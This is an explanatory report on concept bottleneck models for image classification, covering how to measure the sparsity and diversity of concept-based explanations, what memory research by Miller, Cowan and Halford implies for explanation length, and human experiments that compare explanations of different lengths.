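# Measuring the sparsity and diversity of model explanations, and how many concepts people can follow

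## What a concept-based explanation contains, and the two properties to be measured

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's decision in terms of properties that people have names for, such as "webbed feet" or "bone spurs", and gives each property a number for how much it contributed. Most research on such explanations deals with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as species of bird, types of skin lesion or kinds of room. An ordinary classifier computes its decision from long lists of numbers that have no names. A radiologist or birdwatcher can check an explanation in named concepts against the picture.

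Researchers measure two properties of these explanations. Sparsity is how few concepts a single explanation uses. Diversity is how much the explanations in a set differ from one sample to another. A sample is one input to the model, usually an image.

### From an image to a class score

Both properties are easiest to define precisely in a concept bottleneck model (CBM), because the concepts are part of the calculation that produces the decision. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wrote such a model as f(g(x)) in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The function g takes an image x and returns one score per concept, and the function f takes those scores and returns the prediction. The scores are the only information about the image that f receives, hence "bottleneck". For bird identification, they used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Their g scored 112 attributes, such as wing colour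 and beak shape, and their f was a single linear layer, meaning a weighted sum of those scores.

Many later CBMs build g on top of a network that already exists. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, write out the calculation for this common case. First the existing network, the backbone, turns the image into a vector of unnamed numbers. A concept layer then multiplies that vector by a matrix and so produces the concept scores, one for each concept in the vocabulary (all the concepts that the model has available). Training pushes each score up on images that show the concept and down on images that do not. The final layer multiplies the concept scores by a second matrix, which holds one weight for every pairing of a concept with a class, and adds a constant for each class. The class with the highest total is the prediction. For one class and k concepts, this last step is:

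class score = constant + (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + … + (weight k × score k)

Each product on the right is the contribution of one concept to that class. The contributions and the constant add up to the class score exactly, so a full list of them leaves nothing out of the step from concepts to class. (It leaves the step from image to concepts as opaque as before.)

This requires a linear final layer. Koh and colleagues also trained a CBM to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, but its f was a small three-layer neural network, whose output does not split into one term per concept. That model is still a CBM, but it has no contributions in the sense used here.

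The names in the vocabulary can come from several places. Koh and colleagues used a dataset that already had concept labels. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 to list features of each class, and after filtering had 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, a benchmark of general photographs in 1,000 classes. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, first broke the backbone's own features into separate units and then had a language model name each one. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), a person names each unit by looking through the images that activate it most. In every case the name and the score are separate and may not match.

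Information leakage is class information in concept scores that goes beyond the meaning of the concepts' names. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) states in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a single concept leaks information when its learned representation shares more information with the class label than the true concept label does. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model raises its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

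### Gulls and thrushes

An invented model with five concepts and two classes illustrates the arithmetic. Its constants are zero, and x1, x2 and x3 are photographs.

| Concept | Weight for gull | Weight for thrush | Score in x1 | Score in x2 | Score in x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hooked bill | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| webbed feet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| pale breast | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| spotted belly | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
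| long tail | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For x1, the gull score is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 5. Multiplying the same way for the other images gives the contributions to the gull score in the table below. The table omits spotted belly and long tail because they contribute nothing to the gull score in any of the three images.

| Image | Hooked bill | Webbed feet | Pale breast | Gull score | Thrush score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
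| x1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| x3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The model classes all three images as gull.

Explaining these decisions requires both the weights and the scores. Hooked bill has the largest weight for gull, but it contributes nothing in x2, where its score is 0, perhaps because the bill is hidden. In x3 the three scores are equal, but the bill adds as much to the gull score as the feet and breast together because its weight is larger. Hooked bill also has a high score in x3 but adds nothing to the thrush score, since its weight for thrush is 0. This is why De Santis and colleagues require the magnitudes of both the score and the weight when they measure how much a concept counted.

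A list of contributions to a class explains why that class scored as high as it did, but not necessarily why it scored higher than the runner-up. For x2, pale breast makes the largest contribution to gull, 3 out of 4, but it also adds 3 to thrush. Gull's narrow lead comes entirely from webbed feet, and without pale breast gull would still lead, 1 to 0. The case studies in *VLG-CBM* list contributions to the predicted class only, so they have this limitation.

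De Santis and colleagues, like Srivastava and colleagues, standardise the concept scores before the final layer, so that each concept has mean 0 over the training images. A negative score then means the concept is less evident than average, and De Santis and colleagues print it as "NOT webbed feet". If the weight is also negative, the product is positive, so the absence of webbed feet can count in favour of thrush. Standardised scores are almost never exactly zero, so when a contribution in such a model is exactly zero, it is nearly always because the weight is zero.

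### One decision and a whole class

The gull weights (2, 1, 1, 0, 0) are a global explanation. They describe how the model treats the whole class and are the same for every photograph. The contributions (0, 1, 3) from the first three concepts are a local explanation, since they describe only the decision on x2. Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *DiConStruct*, a method that explains existing classifiers through concepts. Their global explanations concern what a model learned during training, and their local explanations concern individual decisions.

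Class weights and local explanations are both useful. De Santis and colleagues plotted the final-layer weights of their ImageNet model for the classes "modem" and "radio", and found that the two share concepts related to antennas and to ports and switches, while indicator lights distinguish the modem and control knobs distinguish the radio. No single photograph would establish this about the classes. Their skin-lesion model misclassified one image as a basal cell carcinoma. The local explanation traced the error to a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", which were not in the image, and setting that contribution to zero corrected the prediction. The class weights would not have helped here, because the error was in the image's concept score.

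Moreira and colleagues built one version of their explainer in which the weights vary from instance to instance. A CBM with a linear final layer instead has weights that are fixed after training, so two images that it assigns to the same class can have different explanations only if their concept scores differ.

### What sparsity and diversity are for

Explanations should be sparse so that people can read them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) prints an explanation of why a scene classifier labelled a picture "bedroom". It lists 37 signed concepts, starting with +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for sofa, and ending with −0.1 for flower. A reader might learn something from the first few concepts. But people can follow only a few at once, and nobody will weigh up the remaining thirty-odd, some of which count towards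 "bedroom" and some against it. *Clarity* (2026), which proposes a combined quality score for concept-based models, also values sparsity because it lets a person inspect the active concepts in each example.

Sparsity has to be a property of what the model uses, because showing only the top of a long explanation leaves the decision dependent on the concepts that were cut. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class in three earlier CBMs. Between 49% and 98% of the predictions changed, depending on the model. In their own model, which they had trained from the start to use about five concepts per class, 0.12% changed. The test is slightly imprecise, since the five largest weights for a class need not be the five largest contributions in a given image. Even so, changes on that scale make it hard to believe that a top-five list from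 those three models accounts for their decisions.

Sparse explanations can still lack diversity. Suppose that every photograph of a gull came with the explanation "hooked bill 4, webbed feet 1". The explanation would be very short, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the photograph beyond the predicted class. The explanations for x1 and x2 are more informative because the bill accounts for most of the gull score in x1 and none of it in x2, so someone checking the two decisions would look at different parts of the two pictures.

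How much explanations can differ depends partly on the training labels. The attribute labels in CUB are noisy, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same labels. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows get the label "black wings". A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would give every crow the same scores and therefore the same explanation, even a crow whose wings are out of sight. Low diversity on CUB may therefore come from the training labels. The knee x-rays are labelled individually, so two patients with the same grade of arthritis can have different concepts marked.

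### Short explanations and small vocabularies

Sparsity is easy to confuse with the size of the vocabulary, but Wang, Tan and Wang (2024) distinguish them in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*. Their method, PACE, explains vision transformers (a common type of image network) after training. They want its explanations to be sparse for each image and also "parsimonious", meaning that the total number of concepts across the whole dataset is small.

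An appendix to the paper illustrates the difference with four concepts and three images, whose explanations are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Each explanation is as sparse as possible because it uses a single concept. But the vocabulary is larger than necessary. The fourth concept is the average of the other three and no image uses it, so one could delete it without loss. The appendix also gives the opposite case, with three concepts and the explanations (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). Here no concept is redundant, but Wang and colleagues say the explanations are not sparse, since each uses two of the three concepts.

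They reach that verdict because they measure sparsity as the share of concepts with values near zero. *Clarity* similarly uses the share of concepts that are inactive. But human readers need the number of concepts to be small. An explanation that uses 50 of 5,000 concepts is too long even though it leaves 99% of the vocabulary unused, whereas two concepts are quick to read even if the vocabulary has only three. In this report, "sparsity" means the number of concepts in an explanation, so a share reported in a paper must be converted to a number before comparison. *Clarity* also counts a concept as active based on its score alone, so a concept with zero weight for the predicted class can make an explanation look longer than it is.

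A large concept vocabulary often allows explanations to be both short and varied. De Santis and colleagues note that ImageNet's pineapple class contains both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field. A model needs many concepts to cover both settings, but only a few for any one photograph. Shrinking the vocabulary may make explanations less accurate. Srivastava and colleagues noticed that LM4CV, an earlier method with a deliberately small concept set, attributed its decisions to concepts that did not match the images. They suggest that it had too few concepts to describe varied pictures, though they base this on example images rather than a controlled comparison. A large vocabulary does not force each class to use every concept. In the model of Oikarinen and colleagues, each ImageNet class has a non-zero weight on roughly 25 to 35 of the 4,505 concepts.

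## What memory research says about how many items people can handle

Many papers on concept-based models limit a class to about five concepts and give human psychology as the reason. They usually cite George Miller's 1956 article on the number seven. Nelson Cowan has since argued for a smaller number. Some papers cite Graeme Halford's work on how many variables a person can relate to one another. In the experiments behind these numbers, people named tones, repeated lists of words and matched sentences to bar charts. None of them read an explanation of a model's decision, so applying the numbers to such explanations needs a separate justification.

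### Miller's two limits

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, mostly reviewed other people's experiments. Some tested how finely people can tell stimuli apart on a single scale, which psychologists call absolute judgment. In one, Pollack played tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second, one at a time, and listeners identified each by number. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three different ones, rarely did with four, and often did with five or more.

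Miller expressed the results in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and each further bit doubles the number of alternatives. However many tones Pollack used, his listeners transmitted no more than about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones without error. Other experimenters found 2.3 bits for loudness (about five levels), 1.9 for saltiness (about four) and 3.2 to 3.9 for the position of a pointer on a line (10 to 15 positions). Miller put the average for all the scales he knew of at about 6.5 categories, with a range of 3 to 15.

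These are counts of levels on one scale. In a concept-based explanation, the nearest equivalent is how finely a reader can judge the length of a bar showing one concept's contribution. The result has no bearing on how many bars the explanation should include.

Miller also found that immediate memory does not hold a fixed amount of information. In an experiment by Hayes, people heard lists read aloud at one item per second and repeated them back. They recalled about nine binary digits and about five one-syllable English words, a much smaller drop than Miller had expected. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so a span of seven digits holds about 23 bits. A word drawn from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so a memory limited to 23 bits would hold only two or three words.

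Miller concluded that the amount of information limits absolute judgment, while the number of items limits memory, almost regardless of how much information each item carries. He called these "quite different kinds of limitations" and suspected it was a coincidence that both limits were about seven.

The same article describes experiments that more closely resemble reading an explanation, though machine-learning papers seldom seem to draw on them. Pollack and Ficks played tones that varied in six properties at once, including frequency, intensity, duration and location, with five possible values for each. Listeners rated all six and transmitted 7.2 bits, enough to identify about 150 kinds of tone. That is 1.2 bits per property, against 2.5 for pitch alone, so people could judge several properties together but judged each less precisely. In another test the tones had eight properties with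 two values each, and listeners transmitted 6.9 of a possible 8 bits.

Miller also guessed that people can judge only about ten properties at once, but added that he had "no objective evidence" for this limit. His guess is the closest the article has to a figure for how many aspects of a thing people can consider together.

### Cowan's four chunks

Cowan (2015) remarks in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* that Miller's article led to rather little research on the numerical limit itself for about 40 years. Cowan (2001) argued in a long review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, that the limit is three to five chunks, averaging about four. A chunk is a group of items that a person holds as one unit.

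In an ordinary memory-span test, people can rehearse the list under their breath and combine items into groups, so they can recall more items than the number of units they hold. Cowan's number is lower because he looked for experiments that made this difficult. In some, experimenters showed a large array of items too briefly for anyone to rehearse it. In others, people had to repeat a single word over and over while the list was presented. He also drew on tasks where performance changes abruptly. For example, people who count objects in a display become markedly slower or less accurate above about four. Cowan's later article, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives a similar range, "3 to 5 meaningful items for young adults".

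*The magic number four: Can it explain Sternberg's serial memory scan data?* (2001), one of the replies printed alongside the 2001 review, argues that a fixed capacity does not account for response times. In Sternberg's task, a person memorises a short list and then says whether a test item was on it. The response time rises linearly with the length of the list. If people held up to four items with equal ease, going from two to three should not slow the response. The reply does not refute a limit near four, but it suggests that each added item makes the task harder well below that limit. If the same is true of concepts in an explanation, each added concept makes the explanation harder to follow, even when there are only a few.

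Cowan listed seven opposing views. Some researchers still accepted Miller's limit of seven items, and others held that the limit depends on elapsed time rather than the number of items. Others thought that storing and processing information have separate limits. The last view on his list, which he thought might be the default at the time, is that each limit is specific to its task and no general number exists. On that view, there is no reason to expect a number from list-learning to apply to explanations.

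### Why a concept is an uncertain unit

Cowan defined a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use at the time. His example is the letter string "fbicbsibmirs". A person who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has four chunks to remember, while someone who doesn't know these American organisations has up to twelve.

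Practice can make chunks much larger. Miller described an experiment by Sidney Smith, who taught people to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5, for instance. Twenty people studied such schemes for five or ten minutes. All the schemes lengthened their spans, but by less than expected, apparently because translating the digits still took effort. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic. He could already remember 12 octal digits (0 to 7), so by using each one to stand for three binary digits, he recalled 36 binary digits. With larger groups he recalled about 40, compared with the usual span of nine.

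An explanation with five concepts may therefore be one chunk to an expert and five to a novice. In the invented gull model, for example, a birdwatcher may recognise "hooked bill, webbed feet, pale breast" as the look of a gull and remember just that. Someone who knows nothing about birds must remember three separate facts.

The number of concepts can also understate how much a reader has to remember. One concept in the skin-lesion model of De Santis and colleagues was "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". It is one entry in the vocabulary, and a dermatologist may know it as a single sign. Other readers have to remember a colour, a shape and an arrangement, and may not know what "nests" means here.

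Cowan's number applies especially poorly to concepts that explain the same class, because his estimates require items with no useful associations between them. He was wary even of his own example, since FBI and IRS are both government agencies and a person could use that link to remember them. The concepts listed for a gull are strongly associated because they occur together on gulls. *Which brain mechanism cannot count beyond four?* (2001), one of the published replies, defines a chunk in visual terms as a collection of features in the same perceptual group, so the layout of a display could also affect the count.

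To find out how many chunks an explanation contains, researchers would have to test the people who will read it. Cowan mentions one method, timing people's recall, which works because people recite the items within a chunk quickly and pause between chunks. He also says that few researchers had tried to measure chunks directly. Without such a test, a count of five concepts describes the model but is only a rough guide to how much a reader has to hold in mind.

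### Halford's interacting variables

Remembering items for later and working with them now are different tasks. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) illustrates this with the sum 79 + 86. Someone doing the sum mentally has to store a partial result, but while adding 9 and 6, they are using both numbers to determine a third. Halford and his colleagues proposed that the limit on working with items depends on how many variables a person has to relate at the same time, which they called relational complexity.

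Their main example is the choice of a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money someone has, it relates two variables, money and restaurant. The importance of the occasion might also matter, and might matter more when there is plenty of money, which makes three variables. Hunger could then lead a person to spend freely unless they are really poor, which makes four. The restaurant itself is one of the four, so three factors determine the outcome.

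Halford and his co-authors reviewed work on reasoning and language and concluded that adults can process about one four-variable relation at a time. They called this a soft limit. People can get around it by breaking a task into sequential steps or by collapsing several variables into one, but they then lose access to the relations among the collapsed variables. A birdwatcher who has turned three concepts into "looks like a gull" may be unable to say which of them mattered most.

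Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested the limit directly in *How many variables can humans process?* They asked people to interpret bar charts of statistical interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people performed at chance on a five-way interaction. They concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process.

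*What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory"?* (Raemon, 2019) quotes much of the method section in a comment. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, chosen because they had experience with such data. Each problem showed invented figures on an everyday topic, such as people's preferences among cakes. Participants had to choose the wording that matched the chart, for example that the preference for fresh over frozen cakes increases from chocolate cakes to carrot cakes. All factors had two values. The researchers kept the amount to read roughly equal by comparing two three-way interactions with one four-way interaction. These expert readers could see all the information, so forgetting is unlikely to explain their failures.

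A University of Queensland release (2005) reports that both performance and confidence fell as the interactions became more complex. It also quotes a warning that a worker with too much to consider may fall back on a simplified version of the task and so make a wrong decision.

The number four in this work sometimes includes the outcome and sometimes does not. In the restaurant example, the outcome is one of the four variables. In the 2005 experiment, a four-way interaction has four factors, and the outcome, the height of the bars, is counted separately. A Wikipedia passage that Raemon quotes gives a lower maximum for most people, three variables including the outcome. For a concept-based explanation, where the outcome is the class score, Halford's limit could mean two, three or four interacting concepts, depending on the version.

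### Whether the limits apply to a list on a screen

A memory limit applies when people have to remember something, but a reader who forgets the third concept in a printed explanation can look at it again. Cowan excluded experiments in which the display "remains visible during recall" from his evidence, because people can then report what they are holding in memory, look again and take in more. Someone with a capacity of four chunks can read a list of twelve concepts in three or more goes. This takes longer, but nothing in Cowan's work implies that it fails.

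Memory matters more when people can no longer see the explanation. An auditor might read fifty explanations and then have to say what the model relies on, or a doctor might have to remember the reasons for one decision while looking at the next patient's scan. A short list should help them, but Cowan's estimate of four items would be a rough guide, because it comes from tasks that prevent people from rehearsing or grouping items, and the auditor and doctor would have time to do both.

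Halford's experiment looks like a better match in one respect, since his participants could see everything and still failed. But they had to relate several variables to one another, which a CBM with a linear final layer doesn't require, even though weighing reasons for and against a decision sounds similar. The class score is a weighted sum, so the concepts don't interact. For example, hooked bill has a weight of 2 for gull whatever the feet look like.

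A reader can therefore take the concepts one at a time. For image x3 in the gull example, the contributions were 4, 2 and 2. Adding the first two gives 6, and adding the third gives 8. Each step relates three numbers (the total so far, the next contribution and the new total). Ramaswamy and colleagues printed a bedroom explanation with 37 concepts, which would take 36 such steps. This would be tedious, and a reader would probably make a mistake somewhere, but the last step would be no more complex than the first. Halford and his co-authors make the same point about counting peas in a box, which takes many steps but demands little at any one moment.

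It would be different if the concepts interacted. Suppose a hooked bill added 4 to the gull score when the feet were webbed and subtracted 4 when they were not, and a spotted belly reversed both effects. A reader would have to check the feet and the belly to know what the bill contributed. The bill, feet, belly and score make four variables, which is already the 1998 limit. Halford's number would be a good reason to keep explanations short for a model that combines its concepts through a neural network, as the knee x-ray model of Koh and colleagues does.

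Interactions between concepts could still matter when an explanation is a weighted sum, because people read it partly to judge whether the decision was sensible, and their own knowledge of the subject need not be additive. For example, hawks also have hooked bills, so a birdwatcher will take a hooked bill as a sign of a gull only if the rest of the bird fits. To decide whether the model was right to give the bill so much weight in a particular photograph, the birdwatcher may have to consider several concepts together. This seems a plausible way to apply Halford's work to explanation length, but the load then depends on the subject and on what the reader knows, so a count of concepts would not measure it.

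Raemon's post describes a similar difficulty with a large diagram of what makes workers productive. Each part made sense to him, but he could not explain the whole even with the diagram in front of him. He thought diagrams help people follow more moving parts and asked by how much, which the memory experiments do not show.

### How concept-model papers arrive at five

In a series of papers from Leibniz University Hannover, the limit of seven became a target of five. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, introduced the SLDD-Model, an image classifier that uses only a few learned features for each class. Citing Miller, they write that humans can consider only 7±2 aspects at once, and they treat this as an upper bound on the average number of features per class. They aim for five so that the model will be "intelligible for all humans".

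Miller's article does not support this bound. His two sevens are the number of levels people can tell apart on a scale and the number of items they can repeat from a list they have just heard, not the number of aspects they consider when they follow a decision. Choosing five to suit "all humans" also seems to treat the "plus or minus two" as a difference between people, with everyone able to manage at least five. The variation Miller reports is mainly between materials, such as binary digits and words, or between scales, such as saltiness and position.

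A model's average can also be within a limit that many of its classes exceed. If half the classes use two features and half use eight, the average is five, but half the classes exceed a limit of seven.

The later papers attribute the number five to Miller instead of presenting it as a cautious choice below his number. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023), a successor to the SLDD-Model, usually uses five features per class "to be easy for all humans to follow", and cites Miller. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the threshold as "grounded in cognitive science", on the grounds that people can comfortably process up to five concepts simultaneously, and also cites Miller. He reports no such finding. The closest results in his article are a span of about five one-syllable words and the observation that people can count five or six dots at a glance.

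Cowan's range of three to five chunks would be a better citation for the number, but it hardly supports the word "comfortably". Five is the top of his range, so a person with an average capacity of four could not hold five unrelated items without grouping or rehearsing them. The range also describes memory, whereas people can look at an explanation instead of having to remember it.

*MonoQPM* also gives a reason that does not depend on psychology. On the datasets used to evaluate its parent model, allowing more than five features per class did not significantly improve performance. *Take 5* reports similar results. On CUB, an ordinary network trained with the paper's method reached 86.6% accuracy, and a version that used an average of at most five features per class, chosen from all 2,048, reached 86.5%. Accuracy fell to 84.0% only when the total number of features was also cut to 50. If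 five features do as well as hundreds, there is little reason to show people more. This is a sound argument for a short explanation, but it would apply equally to four or six features if they reduced accuracy as little.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) treats the psychology more carefully by separating short-term memory from the number of interacting variables people can process. It cites Miller for a memory limit of about seven pieces of information, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips, together with a 2010 paper by Johnson-Laird, for a limit of four or five interacting variables. The memory figure is a fair summary of Miller, but it leaves out Cowan's lower estimate. Halford's work supports four interacting variables but not five, because people performed at chance on five-way interactions.

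These limits are difficult to apply to the paper's own explanations, which are short weighted sums. In one example, a loan applicant receives an interest rate of 8%. A low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history contributes +11. The two effects partly cancel, but they do not interact in Halford's sense, because credit history would add the same 11 points at any debt ratio. A reader could add a third or a sixth term without having to relate more variables at once.

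Koriche and colleagues also give an example of a longer explanation that they consider too much for a reader. It lists six conditions, including income, citizenship and length of employment, that together guarantee approval of a loan. A reader can again check the conditions one by one to see whether an applicant meets them all. Predicting what the model would do if two conditions failed is harder, because the effect of one failure could depend on the other. Halford's limit is relevant to making that prediction, and much less so to checking the list.

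Five is still a reasonable choice. It is close to several of the numbers that psychologists have found, and few people would complain that a list of five is too long. But presenting five as an established limit on what people can follow goes beyond what Miller, Cowan or Halford showed. A direct test would give people explanations of different lengths and measure how well they use them.

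## Experiments with people reading explanations of different lengths

Several researchers have given people explanations of different lengths and measured how well the participants used them. Two closely related studies used lists of rules, and another used a formula for apartment prices. Ramaswamy and colleagues used concepts in photographs, which comes closest to what a CBM provides. All of these studies recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay.

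### Rules about aliens

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed people rules that a machine-learning system had supposedly learned about the tastes of aliens. One rule was that an alien wanted fruit and grains on a windy weekend. Participants saw the rules, the current circumstances and a recommended meal, and decided whether the meal fitted the rules. In a parallel version, the circumstances were symptoms and the meals were drugs. The researchers wrote all the rules by hand and chose aliens so that nobody could rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

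They made the explanations more complex in three ways, each in a separate experiment:

- **Size.** The list had 2, 6 or 10 lines, and the outcome of each rule had 2 or 5 terms.
- **New terms.** The rules relied on one to five invented ideas, such as "windy" for an alien that was checking the news or coughing. The rules either defined the word once and then used it, or spelled out the full phrase each time.
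- **Repetition.** The same condition appeared in between one and five places.

The researchers recruited 600 participants, 100 for each of the two versions of each experiment. They analysed responses from the 452 who did well enough on practice questions.

Longer explanations took longer to check. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds in the food version and 3.3 in the drug version, so a ten-line explanation took 26 to 30 seconds longer than a two-line one. Each new term added 8.4 seconds in the food version and 4.6 in the drug version, and each repetition added a little over 2 seconds. People also liked longer explanations less, rating ten-line ones about 1.3 to 1.5 points below two-line ones on a ten-point scale.

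The effects on accuracy were less clear, and few were statistically significant. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of lines grew, but in the drug version it rose with the number of new terms. Narayanan and her co-authors suggest that some kinds of difficulty may make people slow down and think more carefully.

People were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a phrase each time than when the rules defined a new term for it once, although the researchers had expected the definition to save time. The extra line that a definition adds to the list accounts for part of the difference, though apparently not all of it. Combining several properties into one named concept reduces the number of concepts but may not save readers any time.

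A year later, largely the same team ran a bigger version with 900 people, described in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). It kept the checking task and added two others. In a simulation question, participants used the rules to work out a recommendation themselves. In a counterfactual question, they said whether changing one circumstance would change whether a given recommendation was right.

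New terms again slowed people down, by about 6 seconds each. Each extra line added only 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, about a third of the earlier figure, even though the materials were very similar. The time per line evidently depends on details of the task, so neither figure is safe to use for other kinds of explanation. Repetition had no significant effect on time, and none of the changes to the explanations had a significant effect on accuracy.

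The stable accuracy partly reflects the experiment's design. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they could take longer over hard questions. They also dropped everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900. Many of those they dropped were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules hard to follow. Pay could also have affected the ratings because, as Lage and colleagues point out, people who earn a fixed sum per task have a reason to prefer whatever they can finish quickly.

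The kind of question affected response time and perceived difficulty more than the length of the explanation did. In the experiment on explanation size, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and rated them one point harder on a five-point scale. Lengthening the explanation from two lines to ten added only 8 to 9 seconds and 0.4 points. A length that suits someone who wants to know why a loan was approved may therefore be too long for someone who wants to know what would have changed the decision.

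An extra concept in a weighted sum might also take more effort to follow than an extra rule in a list. Someone reading a list of rules can scan for the line that applies and skip the others. In a weighted sum every term counts, so a reader who skips some of them may get the wrong total.

Shorter explanations are not always more useful. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Kulesza and others varied how complete a recommendation system's explanations were and found that completeness was important for helping people form an accurate picture of how the system worked.

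### Apartment prices from two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested people on a model that predicted New York apartment prices. The model multiplied each feature, such as floor area, by a weight and added up the results. The final layer of most CBMs does the same with concept scores.

In their first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had help from a model that used either two or eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models made the same predictions after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the four groups with a model therefore came from how the researchers presented it.

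Participants first practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 other people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, and got much the same results.

People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. The difference from the other three groups was about 12 times its standard error in the first experiment and 10 times in the second, far too large to be chance. People who could see all eight weights were the worst at guessing predictions, worse even than people who saw no weights, and their own price estimates were also the least accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same result in both experiments.

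So showing eight terms can be worse than showing none, at least for this task. But the task was harder than reading an explanation of a CBM's decision usually is. To work out a prediction, participants had to multiply eight values by their weights, some of which were large sums of money, and then add the results. With a list of contributions, a reader only has to add. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how people cope with a table of class weights than with a list of contributions.

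A short explanation also affected people's decisions less than their guesses about the model. The researchers expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature model, but found no significant difference. Following the model more closely would have helped people, because it was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, people rated their confidence in the clear two-feature model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this.

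Seeing the weights even made some mistakes harder to catch. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they overpriced apartments with many bathrooms. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and people who could see the weights gave estimates closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not (p = 0.003). For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly on this measure.

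Two later experiments suggest why. In one, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who were then shown its weights corrected its mistakes better than people shown the weights in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. If so, this is a serious problem for explanations in general, since catching mistakes is one of the main reasons to provide them.

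These experiments compared only explanations with two terms and explanations with eight. Eight terms were much harder than two, but the experiments don't show whether five would be closer in difficulty to two or to eight.

### Recognising 8, 16 or 32 concepts in a photograph

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the study most relevant to concept-based explanations. They wanted to know how many concepts people could reason with, because some existing methods used very large sets, up to 1,197 concepts in one case.

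Each of the 125 participants saw only one kind of explanation. People in the three concept groups looked at a photograph of a scene, such as a shop or a room in a house, and ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts it contained. The screen showed a running score for each of four possible classes, calculated from the concepts they had ticked. They then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. Instead of concepts, a fourth group saw ten example images for each class, all of which the model had assigned to that class.

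The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation, when applied to the concepts labelled in the dataset, gave the same class as the model. Anyone who ticked exactly those concepts would therefore see the model's class score highest.

| Explanation | People | Recall of concepts | Median time per image | Accuracy on the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 17.4 s | 64.8% ± 23.9 |
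| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 27.5 s | 63.2% ± 26.9 |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 46.2 s | 63.6% ± 22.2 |
| 10 example images per class | 25 | none | 11.6 s | 60.0% ± 30.2 |

Recall is the share of the concepts present in a photograph that people ticked. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. For the concept groups, accuracy is how often the model's class had the highest score, given the concepts people ticked. It is not based on the class they chose at the end.

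Recall fell as the lists got longer, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the groups were small and people varied a lot. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, the drop of 14.9 points from 8 to 32 concepts is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The drops from 8 to 16 concepts and from 16 to 32 are only about 1.3 and 0.6 times their standard errors, so either could easily be due to chance.

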